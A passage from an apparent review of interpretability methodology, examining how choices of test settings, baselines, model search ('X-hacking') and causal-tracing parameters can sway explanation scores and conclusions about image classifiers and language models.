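Even normalisation, which seems the most harmless of these, can make one stray pixel look like a change in the whole explanation if it divides each map by its largest score. Adebayo and colleagues scaled every map to run from −1 to 1, while Binder and colleagues recommend dividing by the root mean square. Suppose a map of 224 by 224 pixels has a root mean square score of 1 and a largest score of 4, and a single pixel then jumps to 10. Dividing by the largest score shrinks every other pixel by 60% compared with before, while dividing by the root mean square shrinks them by about 0.1%.

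The repairs also require choosing the noise level, the number of copies and the number of bins. Like the replacement value in a deletion test, these choices can determine which explanation method scores best. Hedström and colleagues chose 100 bins because standard statistical rules gave inconsistent results and 100 worked robustly across their experiments. They advise against relying on any single measure.

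The original version of the test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised a new image classifier layer by layer, starting from the output, and measured how much its maps changed. Pearson correlation showed more similarity than rank correlation did. The paper interprets the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test can't support that conclusion, because maps of fresh random noise would be even less similar.

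### Building the answer into the data

At best, randomisation shows that a map depends on the network. Testers can check whether the map is right only if they know the right answer, so they usually build one into the test.

In the CLEVR-XAI benchmark, a network answers questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. A map scores well if it highlights the objects the question is about. This is still a localisation score, but because the designers control the scenes, accidental cues such as watermarks are easier to rule out than in photographs.

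Climate researchers have used synthetic data with a more detailed known answer. The number to predict is the sum of contributions from each place on a map, and the correct score for a place is its contribution. LRP with α = 1, β = 0, which researchers had liked for its clean-looking maps, cannot reproduce the negative contributions because it never assigns negative relevance.

Both designs depend on the network having learned what the designers intended. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang and colleagues point out that a network which perfectly separates squares from circles might use whole squares, straight edges or only corners. A map that marked only the corners might then be faithful but score poorly. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network has learned what was intended, since their own network ignored the objects in the centre.

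### Building the answer into the network

Their alternative, setting the weights by hand, works as follows. Each picture contains patches of several known colours on a plain background, and the network must say which colour covers the most pixels. To detect a colour, it first needs to recognise whole numbers. The function

I_{>i}(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if the whole number x is greater than i, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting I_{>5} from I_{>4} leaves 1 only when x is exactly 5. A pixel has three such numbers, for red, green and blue. The network adds the three detectors and subtracts 2, so the result is 1 if all three match and 0 after the ReLU if any of them doesn't. Later layers count the matching pixels. One version of this network has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, about half as many as a small conventional network.

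Every pixel of a target colour adds exactly 1 to that colour's score, so the correct map gives all those pixels the same value. The correct map also depends on which output the analyst explains. If a picture has 300 orange pixels and 200 blue ones, the blue pixels have no effect on the raw score for orange. But they lower the probability of orange, so an explanation of the probability should give them negative values. Simonyan and colleagues also had to choose between explaining the raw score and the probability, but they had no known answer.

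Zhang and colleagues score a map by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of the map's total absolute score that falls on relevant pixels. Recall is the average absolute score of the relevant pixels, after scaling the map to run from −1 to 1. If four relevant pixels and one irrelevant pixel all score 0.5, precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.5. Because of the scaling, one extreme pixel can lower the recall of an otherwise accurate map. They also score the positive and negative parts of a map separately.

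DeepSHAP, an attribution method that compares the input with baselines, marked the coloured patches correctly but gave positive scores to some pixels and negative scores to their neighbours, even when the colours were similar. Showing absolute values, as Smilkov and colleagues preferred for ImageNet, would have hidden this fault and made the maps look more accurate than they were.

Zhang and colleagues can also make the network behave unpredictably on colours it was not designed for, by adding channels that respond to any such colour and connecting them at random to the layers that count pixels. This imitates how a trained network behaves on pictures unlike its training data. Covering part of the picture with an unfamiliar grey would then change the output both by removing coloured pixels and by activating the random channels. They conclude that the usual tests of faithfulness, which alter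 the input, are unreliable. Because the correct map is known, this is more direct evidence against those tests than a disagreement between two deletion tests.

### From planted features to learned ones

A hand-built network can show that a method or a setting fails, but success on it doesn't show that the method or setting will work on other networks. Under the test Zhang and colleagues define, a claim that a method works for a whole class of networks is refuted if the method does badly on one network in that class. They also warn that scores from designed networks alone could be biased. A network that counts coloured pixels gives each one equal weight, whereas a network trained on photographs may combine fur, outline and background in ways that no designer would choose.

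This problem arises in practice when an analyst tunes a setting on a planted cue. Suppose the cue is a small patch, and the analyst picks the occlusion square that marks it most precisely. The analyst has then chosen the setting by checking maps against a correct answer, regardless of how they looked. But as with the tennis balls, that square could still be too small to reveal a larger cue that another network had learned from photographs.

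## Deliberate searches for a wanted result

In most of the cases so far, researchers didn't record what they hoped to see, so it is hard to tell how much their expectations influenced their settings. In two other studies, researchers chose a result first and then had a computer search for defensible choices that would produce it. Such a search measures how much freedom analysts have to reach a result they want, but not how often they use it.

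In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) varied the settings of a deletion test while keeping the attribution methods fixed. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) varied the model and used the same explanation method throughout.

### Eighteen ways to run one test

Anyone who runs a deletion test has to decide how many pixels to remove at each step, what to replace them with, whether to rescale the maps beforehand, and how to turn the resulting curve of class probabilities into a single score. Wickstrøm and colleagues always used the area under the curve as the score, so lower is better. For the other choices, they collected options that were common in published papers:

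- **Pixels removed per step:** 14, 28 or 56 for small pictures, and 112, 224 or 448 for ImageNet.
- **Replacement:** Gaussian noise, uniform noise or a blurred copy.
- **Rescaling (normalisation):** on or off.

These options give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. Wickstrøm and colleagues call such a collection the feasible set, the settings a competent analyst could defend for the task. They left out other common choices, such as removing the least important pixels first or stopping once the predicted class changes. But the 18 combinations may amount to only nine different tests, because standardising a map by its mean and spread doesn't change the order of its pixels, so the test would remove the same pixels at each step.

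They compared LRP, the plain gradient (which they call Saliency) and KernelSHAP, a method that estimates a feature's average effect by switching many combinations of features on and off. The pictures were handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (FashionMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST) and ImageNet photographs. Sample sizes ranged from 100 photographs to 1,000 digits. The starting settings for the small pictures were 28 pixels per step, uniform noise and no rescaling.

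Changing one of these settings moved LRP from worst to best on MNIST. Replacing pixels with a blurred copy instead of uniform noise improved its score from 25.19 to 19.31 (lower is better). The gradient's score worsened from 20.23 to 22.96, dropping it from best to second, and KernelSHAP's worsened from 23.94 to 24.87, putting it last. The methods and the network were the same in both tests.

One possible reason is that the digits are white on black. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, uniform noise leaves a stroke at about half its brightness on average, so the network may still be able to read the digit. A map that marked the strokes accurately would then get a poor score. This would be a reason to avoid uniform noise on these pictures if someone thought of it beforehand, but it could also be given afterwards by someone who wanted LRP to win.

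### Favouring one method over another

Wickstrøm and colleagues define two kinds of manipulation. In intra-manipulation, the analyst looks at a single attribution method and picks the test settings that give it the best score. In inter-manipulation, the analyst wants a particular method m to do well against its rivals. When higher scores are better, the search maximises

F(m) − Σ F(m′),

where F is the test score and the sum runs over the rival methods m′. For a score where lower is better, the direction is reversed. The search can succeed by improving the favoured method's score or by making the rivals' scores worse. With only 18 combinations, a computer can simply try them all.

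On the X-rays, the search could make any of the three methods come first. On MNIST, it could put LRP or the gradient first, but not KernelSHAP. On FashionMNIST and ImageNet, the gradient stayed first whichever method the search favoured. In eight cases, the favoured method was not already first at the starting settings, and the search put it first in three of them. Some of the wins were narrow. On the X-rays, for example, KernelSHAP beat the gradient with a score of 19.55 to 19.95.

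The scores for single methods improved much more. Intra-manipulation cut them by 66% to 82% across the three methods and four sets of pictures. But part of that improvement seems to come from how the test adds up its results.

### Fewer steps, smaller scores

A poster by Wickstrøm and colleagues plots the network's prediction score on a scale from 0 to 1, so a faithfulness score of 25 must be an area under the curve that was not divided by the number of steps. A 28 by 28 image has 784 pixels, so removing 14, 28 or 56 at a time takes 56, 28 or 14 steps. If the class probability averaged 0.5 throughout, the area would be about 28, 14 or 7. Removing 56 pixels at a time instead of 14 would therefore lower the score by three quarters without any improvement in the map or the network's response.

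The MNIST results fit this explanation closely.

| Test settings | LRP | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting settings | 25.19 | 20.23 | 23.94 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 37.79 | 46.23 | 50.77 |
| Chosen to favour the gradient | 51.41 | 41.57 | 49.25 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 12.07 | 9.72 | 11.53 |

Every score is about 0.48 times its starting value in the row that favours KernelSHAP, and between 2.04 and 2.06 times its starting value in the row that favours the gradient. These are the changes to expect if the search only halved or doubled the number of steps. They leave the order of the methods the same, although doubling the steps also doubles the gradient's apparent lead. The order does change in the row that favours LRP. The scores in that row are close to twice those from the blur test, so the replacement probably caused most of this change.

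The same arithmetic probably explains much of the improvement in single-method scores, since the tests with the fewest steps should produce the lowest areas. If the winning settings used half as many steps as the starting ones, halving the starting scores for a fair comparison would shrink the improvements from 66–82% to about 33–64%. This is an inference from the published scores, and Wickstrøm and colleagues do not report it.

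Even the remaining improvement is not evidence of better explanations, because only the test changed. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same settings. Dividing the area by the number of steps would remove the arithmetic problem, but not the effect of the replacement. The automated searches for LRP rules also depend on such scores, so their results can change with the test settings.

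Wickstrøm and colleagues point out that localisation scores are harder to manipulate because they have few or no settings. This is an advantage, but a score that is hard to manipulate can still measure plausibility instead of faithfulness.

### Ranking methods across every setting

As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank. Instead of choosing one combination of test settings, the analyst runs the test with all of them, ranks the methods each time and averages the ranks:

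r = (1/|A|) Σ R(a)/M.

Here A is the feasible set, |A| is the number of settings in it, M is the number of methods, and R(a) is a method's rank under setting a, counting from 0. When lower scores are better, rank 0 is the best. With three methods, each test gives values of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, so the average over the methods is always 0.33.

This solves the problem with the number of steps, because it compares the methods only under identical settings. Picking a favourable setting from the set also becomes pointless, since every setting counts. Across all four sets of pictures, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41, with spreads of 0.14, 0.31 and 0.30. LRP's lead over KernelSHAP is about one sixteenth of a place. The gradient is further behind, but each method's rank varied so much between settings that the averages poorly predict the result of any particular test.

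Some reported figures are also hard to reconcile. On ImageNet, the gradient's average of 0.41 means some other method came first in at least 11 of the 18 settings. Yet the searches that favoured LRP and KernelSHAP both ended on settings where the gradient was first. Either some figures are wrong or the searches did not directly optimise for first place. LRP has a spread of 0.00 on the X-rays and on ImageNet, which would mean its rank never changed, but its averages of 0.21 and 0.26 are possible only if its rank did change.

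Ranking still leaves room for manipulation because someone has to choose the feasible set, so the poster's claim that ranking "removes the possibility for manipulation" is too strong. The set used here contains two kinds of noise and one kind of blur, so a method that does well under noise has an advantage. An analyst could shift the balance by adding two more blur radii, each defensible. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that a badly chosen set could make manipulation worse.

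They also warn that the ranks depend on which methods are compared. Suppose A beats B in two settings and B beats A in a third, so A has the better average rank. If methods C and D are added and come last in the first two settings but between B and A in the third, A's ranks become 0, 0 and 3 (0 is best), and B's become 1, 1 and 0. B now has the better average, although the results of A and B are the same as before. A researcher could therefore affect the ranking by including several weak variants of a method.

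Averaging also gives a poor test the same weight as a good one. If uniform noise leaves digits readable, a third of the rankings averaged for MNIST come from a test with a known fault. It would be better to drop that option for a stated reason before ranking anything. The average rank is most useful for showing whether a result depends on the settings. Researchers should publish the ranks for each setting and each set of pictures alongside the average.

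### Criteria that prefer different explanations

All 18 combinations apply the same basic criterion, which is that removing important pixels should lower the score. Other criteria of faithfulness ask for something else. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, a paper from 2026, describes each criterion in three parts:

- **Comparisons:** the altered inputs that the tester runs through the model.
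- **Assessment:** the response from the model that counts in the explanation's favour.
- **Aggregation:** the way the tester combines the responses into one score.

Wickstrøm and colleagues compared different numbers of pixels per step and different replacements. They kept the assessment and the aggregation fixed, so they explored only some of the available choices.

The 2026 paper rewrites eight published criteria in these terms and sorts them into three groups. Some criteria require the attribution scores to predict how the output will change. Others, such as the deletion test, require the output to change when the tester disturbs the features the explanation marks. The rest, such as the insertion test, require the output to stay close to the original when the marked features are present, or when only the unmarked features change.

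A small example shows that these requirements can conflict. A model has four features, each on or off, and outputs 20 when all of them are on. Switching off one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The table gives scores for three explanations of this output. The last two criteria use only the two features with the highest attributions.

| Attributions to features 1–4 | Error in predicting single removals (lower is better) | Fall when only the top two stay on (lower is better) | Fall when the top two go off (higher is better) |
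|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each criterion. The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but its top two features produce an output of only 1 on their own. Feature 1 matters a great deal when the other features are present but very little when only feature 2 is, and no single list of four numbers can describe all of this.

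The paper concludes that such disagreements are not measurement errors. An explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is accurate, but a list of scores doesn't specify the claim. It could be a prediction about the effect of removing features one at a time, or a claim that certain features are enough to produce the output. The analyst has to decide which claim matters for the explanation's purpose.

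### Letting the purpose decide

The paper tests this on refused loans. Lenders in the United States must tell refused applicants the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile and dividing the difference in score among the factors. This profile is a baseline, like those in Integrated Gradients. Their example used a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every factor. The 2026 paper argues for a reference close to the approval threshold, because lenders should tell applicants where they fell short of qualifying.

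The purpose does not settle every choice. In another of the paper's examples, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the score for default risk by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The bank's procedure splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting any other factor. If the applicant's credit use was misreported, nothing in the notice would lead the applicant to check it.

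Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. A penalty might apply whenever at least one of two factors is bad. If both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the method would attribute none of the penalty to either factor.

Reasoning like this can rule out some settings before anyone sees the results, which a search over all the settings cannot do. It doesn't stop an analyst from seeing which method wins and then finding a purpose that suits it. The paper proves that criteria can conflict, but it includes no experiments, so it doesn't show how often they do on ordinary models. The framework also doesn't cover tests that change the model, such as removing pixels and retraining.

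### Changing the model instead

Sharma and colleagues searched for a wanted explanation among many models trained on the same data. They call this X-hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that gives a significant result. An X-hacker reports a model that is accurate enough and has a convenient explanation. For example, a company might want a model that appears to ignore a protected characteristic.

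The explanation method was the same throughout. It was KernelSHAP, with a feature's importance defined as the average absolute size of its scores over 100 test cases. What varied was the type of model, its settings and the preparation of the data. Sharma and colleagues called a model defensible if it was at least as accurate as a baseline model, a random forest with default settings. ("Baseline" here means a model to beat, not the reference input of Integrated Gradients.)

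They used 23 datasets in which a model has to sort the rows of a table into two classes. For each dataset, they recorded the baseline model's most important feature. They then ran auto-sklearn, a program that automatically tries many models, for one hour, optimizing only for accuracy. Afterwards they checked whether that feature had dropped out of the top three in any model more accurate than the baseline.

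For about a third of the datasets, the search found no such model. For a similar share, almost every more accurate model had displaced the feature, so the default model's explanation was the unusual one. An analyst with one of those datasets could usually change the explanation without cheating, simply by improving on the default model.

Deliberate searches could also reverse the direction of an effect. In a heart disease dataset, the baseline and some other models showed either a positive relationship between height and predicted disease or none. Several models more accurate than the baseline showed a negative relationship. An analyst could publish one of those as evidence that tall people have less heart disease and leave out the rest.

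### How fast a guided search works

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues searched for models that would maximise accuracy while minimising the importance of a chosen feature. They ran the search for 12 hours on each of 92 features, the top four from every dataset. They compared Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next model to try, with choosing models at random.

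They report that the guided search was three times faster on average. Where guidance helped, the guided search reached the random search's best result three hours sooner on average. Where the random search did better, it reached the guided search's best result about 55 minutes sooner. The threefold figure appears to be the ratio of these two head starts, so it does not mean that the guided search finished in a third of the time.

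For 15 of the 23 datasets, the guided search found a defensible model without the original top feature in its top three within an hour. Finding the first such model took between 3 seconds and 55 minutes, with a median of 47 seconds. Sharma and colleagues describe the guided search as about ten times faster than the first approach, which waits a full hour for auto-sklearn to finish before looking for a suitable model.

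For 20 of the 92 features, neither search found a defensible model. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that those features resist manipulation, but it may only mean that the default random forest was hard to beat on those datasets, and a longer search might succeed.

Their definition of "defensible" also matters, because a stricter bar would leave less room for choosing a result. If the baseline is 80% accurate and the best possible model is 86% accurate, an analyst could leave out a feature worth 5 percentage points and still report a model that beats the baseline. Accuracy also can't be relied on to check the explanation. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested three explanation methods on 32 datasets and found that explanation quality did not always follow predictive performance.

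### Redundant columns

X-hacking is possible largely because different features can carry the same information. Suppose two columns, a and b, always have equal values, and a = b = 1 in the row being explained. The models 2a, 2b and 5a − 3b make identical predictions on every row. With a baseline of zero, their attributions to a and b are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (5, −3). An analyst can therefore choose a model in which feature a appears decisive or irrelevant, or in which b counts against the outcome, without losing any accuracy.

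Sharma and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data in which two features measured the same quantity with varying amounts of noise. When the features carried the same information, shifting importance from one to the other did not reduce accuracy. The more independent information each feature had, the more the shift reduced accuracy. They conclude that when all the features are independent, nobody can manipulate the explanation without changing the model's accuracy. Redundancy in a dataset is therefore a useful warning sign that explanations could be manipulated, although an analyst willing to give up some accuracy can still manipulate them when there is little redundancy.

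When an analyst chooses a setting for a fixed model because the map looks plausible, the explanation can misdescribe that model. In X-hacking, the explanation can be perfectly faithful. The model 2b ignores a, for example, so an explanation that gives a no credit is correct. The analyst misleads readers by suggesting that the explanation reveals something about the data, or that any good model would have given the same one. Even a perfect test of faithfulness would not detect this, because it checks an explanation only against its own model.

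An analyst can also combine the two practices by choosing a convenient model and then the explanation settings that make it look best.

### Looking for signs of a search

Sharma and colleagues propose two ways to detect X-hacking. In the first, a reviewer with access to the data trains many plausible models and draws a histogram of the explanation's values across them, such as the slope for height. If the published value lies far in a tail or outside the histogram, the authors may have searched for it.

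The second method compares the steps in the authors' code with those in their paper, or with common practice in the field. A reviewer can draw each analysis as a diagram of connected steps and count the changes needed to turn one into the other. The method requires access to the code, and Sharma and colleagues note that the analyses available for comparison may not follow good practice.

A histogram is better at showing how much an explanation depends on the model than at catching a dishonest analyst. A reviewer who flags the most extreme 2% of values will flag about 20 of every 1,000 honest analysts, assuming they choose models the same way the reviewer does. But a dishonest analyst can avoid being flagged by choosing an explanation that a third of good models share. Sharma and colleagues describe a version of the search that penalises results for being too obvious. On the datasets where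 almost every better model displaced the top feature, an analyst who honestly reported the default model would look suspicious in the histogram.

Neither study establishes how often researchers do any of this. Sharma and colleagues say that they have no evidence of X-hacking "in the wild", and Wickstrøm and colleagues manipulated only their own tests. Researchers could investigate by building histograms for many published papers and checking where the reported values fall. If the values fell unusually often in the tail that suited the paper's argument, that would suggest selection but not prove it, because researchers also follow conventions, and a whole field may use the same unusual model for reasons unrelated to its explanations.

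## Noise and window settings in causal tracing of language models

Attribution methods score the parts of an input, but researchers also want to know which parts of the model produce an answer. With language models, they often change the model's internal values and record how the output changes. These experiments have settings too, but plausibility means something different here. Most people expect an attribution map to mark the horse in a photo of one, but hardly anyone has an intuition about which of a model's 48 layers should recall a fact. Researchers are instead drawn to a tidy account of the mechanism, in which a few neighbouring layers or a small set of components do one recognisable job. The settings strongly affect how tidy the account looks, but there is little evidence that researchers have chosen them for that reason.

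### Copying an activation into a damaged run

A language model splits its prompt into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. The outputs of these components are called activations.

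Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used a version called causal tracing to find where the 48-layer GPT-2 XL recalls facts. One of the prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. **Clean run:** The analyst runs the model on the prompt and saves every activation.
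2. **Corrupted run:** The analyst adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" and runs the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. **Patched run:** The analyst repeats the corrupted run but, at one token and one layer, replaces the activation with the saved clean one. The later layers then run as usual.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the copied activation carried information that the model needed. Two differences measure this:

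total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(patched) − P(corrupted).

Meng and colleagues averaged these measurements over 1,000 facts that the model completed correctly. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Apart from the expected effects just before the answer, the strongest recovery came from restoring middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring everything the model had computed for that token up to layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points. Restoring only MLP outputs raised it by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at the same token. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve a fact as the model processes the end of the name.

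An analyst who repeats causal tracing has to choose how to corrupt the prompt, how much noise to add, how many layers to restore at once and how to measure recovery of the original output.

### Settings that made the effects visible

Meng and colleagues set the noise to three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings. With noise of one standard deviation, the corrupted run was so similar to the clean one that there was little to restore. This is a reason to choose noise that produces a large effect somewhere, but it doesn't favour any particular layer. They also tried uniform noise, noise that matched the distribution of real embeddings, and corrupting an extra token. These gave similar patterns, with somewhat weaker effects.

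The choice of window is more questionable. Restoring one MLP at a time had "generally negligible" effects, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together and plotted the result near the middle of the ten. They took the weak effects of single layers as a sign that information builds up over several layers. That may be right, but widening the window after the narrow one had shown little is a clear example of a researcher degree of freedom.

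Two other results did not depend on the window. One is the 8.7-point recovery, which came from a single layer. The other is that restoring the early layers no longer helped when the MLPs were frozen in their corrupted state, which also suggests that the MLPs matter. There is also no sign that the settings were tuned towards an expected answer, since the paper describes the strong effect at the end of the name as a new discovery.

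*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) then applied the same code to another model, the 28-layer GPT-J, and used the results to choose which MLPs to edit.

### Swapping the subject instead of adding noise

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts with GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but with swapped subjects the peak was hardly noticeable. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

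Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model by giving it inputs unlike any in its training data, much as grey patches do to image classifiers. They tested this on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Certain attention heads in this model copy the name they attend to. On clean prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise on the second "John", they put 0.26 on Mary and 0.21 on John. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the second "John" with "Mary", which made "John" the right answer, the heads attended to John much as they normally attend to the right name.

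They then restored the heads that control these name-copying heads. Recovery was 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise, where 1 is full recovery. The noise had therefore damaged more than the information it was supposed to remove.

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping where possible, but they don't claim that results from noise are illusory. Swapping sometimes gives the sharper picture. When GPT-J did addition and subtraction, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times as strong as noise did. An analyst who wanted a sharp peak could try both methods and choose the one that produced it.

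The results also depend on which tokens the analyst corrupts. Corrupting the second "John" revealed at most one of the three main name-copying heads, while corrupting the first "John" and "Mary" revealed all three in five of the six combinations of corruption method and outcome measure.

Zhang and Nanda come closest to judging a setting by plausibility in a test where the model completes a range of years. They call the results of swapping "fairly reasonable" because four of the heads matched earlier studies, and they call the plots "easily interpretable", while noise gave scattered results. Agreement with the earlier studies is some evidence, because those studies used more sophisticated methods. Zhang and Nanda's main argument for swapping is the damage that noise does inside the model, which anyone can measure without judging which explanation is neater.

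### Probabilities, raw scores and windows

Meng and colleagues measured recovery by the probability of the right answer. The main alternative is the logit difference, the raw score of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Zhang and Nanda used both measures to compare the last token of the subject's name with the middle tokens. The table shows the total effect at the last token divided by that at the middle tokens.

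| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise as the corruption and logit difference as the measure of recovery, the middle tokens of the name mattered more than the last one. So the claim that the model recalls a fact at the end of the name depends a good deal on how the analyst measures recovery.

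Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer, because it can't fall below zero. In one experiment with names, the corrupted run gave the right name a probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for negative effects meant −0.027 or lower. One head known to oppose the right name scored −0.022, so they missed it when they used probability but detected it when they used the logit difference.

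Restoring a window of MLPs together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of restoring each one separately. In the original setup, which corrupts the input with noise and measures the effect in probability, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high for windows of three, five and ten layers. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring a window may block corrupted information, or that several layers may together compute something that none can compute alone.

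The probability scale may account for some of this gap. Suppose the right answer is 4 points behind its only rival in raw score, and each of five layers adds 1 point when restored. The probability of the right answer starts at 1.8%. Restoring one layer raises it by 2.9 percentage points, so the five separate gains add up to about 15 percentage points. Restoring all five together raises it by 71 percentage points, even though the layers don't interact. The probability scale can't explain the whole gap, because windows typically had an advantage of at least 20% across all combinations of measure and corruption method.

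Real interactions between parts of a model make the choice harder. Suppose two parts, A and B, are both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

| The model gives the right answer if | Restore A in the corrupted run | Restore A and B | Switch A off in the clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B is on | Answer returns | Answer returns | Answer stays |
| A and B are both on | No effect | Answer returns | Answer disappears |

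Switching off one part at a time misses the mechanism in the first model, and restoring one part at a time misses it in the second. An analyst can have good reasons to use a window, but usually doesn't know which kind of model they are studying.

A window can also move the peak. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, point out that a ten-layer window plotted at layer 5 of GPT-J restores layers 1 to 10, while one plotted at layer 1 restores only layers 1 to 5. This favours layer 5 over the layers before it. With smaller windows, many peaks moved towards the first and last layers.

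### Circuits that score above 100%

Some researchers look for a circuit, a set of components and connections that together carry out a task. To test one, they disable the rest of the model and check how well the circuit reproduces the full model's output. They call this the circuit's faithfulness, a narrower use of the word than in the rest of this discussion. For the task with John and Mary, the usual score is

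100 × (logit difference with only the circuit intact) / (logit difference in the full model).

In the original report, the circuit for this task in GPT-2 small scored 87%. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in other ways. They disabled connections instead of whole components, replaced activations with those from another prompt instead of an average, and disabled activations at every token instead of only where the circuit specified. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did, while others gave scores below 0%, meaning it preferred the wrong name.

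The discoverers described their circuit as connections at particular tokens, so the test that best fits their claim disables the other connections at those tokens. The median score on this test was well above 100%. Miller and colleagues write that the discoverers would have been much less confident in the circuit if they had seen such scores. They don't suggest that anyone tried several tests and reported the most convenient one.

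The score even depends on whether the analyst averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the differences first and then dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to about 538%. On the real circuit, a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can look reasonable even when the circuit behaves quite unlike the model on many prompts.

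Miller and colleagues found that seven earlier studies each used a different combination of settings. They also used a tiny model whose correct circuits were known because it had been compiled from a program instead of trained. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. The correct circuit must include this connection if activations are replaced with zeros, which destroys the position information, but can omit it if they are replaced with activations from another prompt, where the positions are the same. When the correct circuit was defined using the same kind of replacement as the search, all three automatic search methods they tested recovered it perfectly.

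As with the baseline in Integrated Gradients, the replacement is part of the question, so researchers should choose it before they see the scores.

### Edits as a check on the trace

Besides using causal tracing, Meng and colleagues developed ROME, a method that edits the weights of one MLP to change a fact, for example so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris. ROME's success in the middle layers seemed to confirm that facts were stored there.

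Hase and colleagues tested this link with 652 facts that GPT-J knew, editing each fact separately at nine layers. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work better at layers with a large tracing effect for that fact. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

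These figures slightly exaggerate the case, because ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer except the last, with average scores above 96%, which left tracing little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also measured whether the edits carried over to paraphrased prompts. On that measure, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variation, and tracing still added only 2.4 percentage points. Across four editing methods and five kinds of edit, tracing never added more than 3.2 points to the explained variation in the main measure of success.

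They conclude that tracing and editing are suited to different questions, perhaps because an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Tracing may still correctly identify where the model carries the information. But since edits work in almost any layer, the success of ROME is weak evidence that the noise level and window used in causal tracing gave the right map.

### Random networks and rival circuits

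In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers deliberately made no correction for the huge number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many findings about the insides of models need a similar control. It proposes repeating the whole analysis on networks with random weights, which extends the randomisation test for image maps into a significance test:

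p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks).

The paper tries this on probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. In the final layers of another model, a probe that located places on the globe clearly did better than probes on randomised versions of that model, although much of the information was already in the embeddings.

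These experiments do not test activation patching, and a fully random network would be a poor control for causal tracing. It would give "Seattle" almost no probability as the location of the Space Needle, so there would be almost none to restore. The paper also suggests randomising one block of layers or using a partly trained model, either of which might be more informative.

Its objection to patching is that a large effect doesn't show that the restored component is the only place where the model recalls the fact, even though the effect itself is a well-defined number. In the model that needs only A or B, restoring either one brings the answer back completely. A circuit with A alone, one with B alone and one with both would all get perfect scores, and preferring the smallest circuit would rule out only the one with both.

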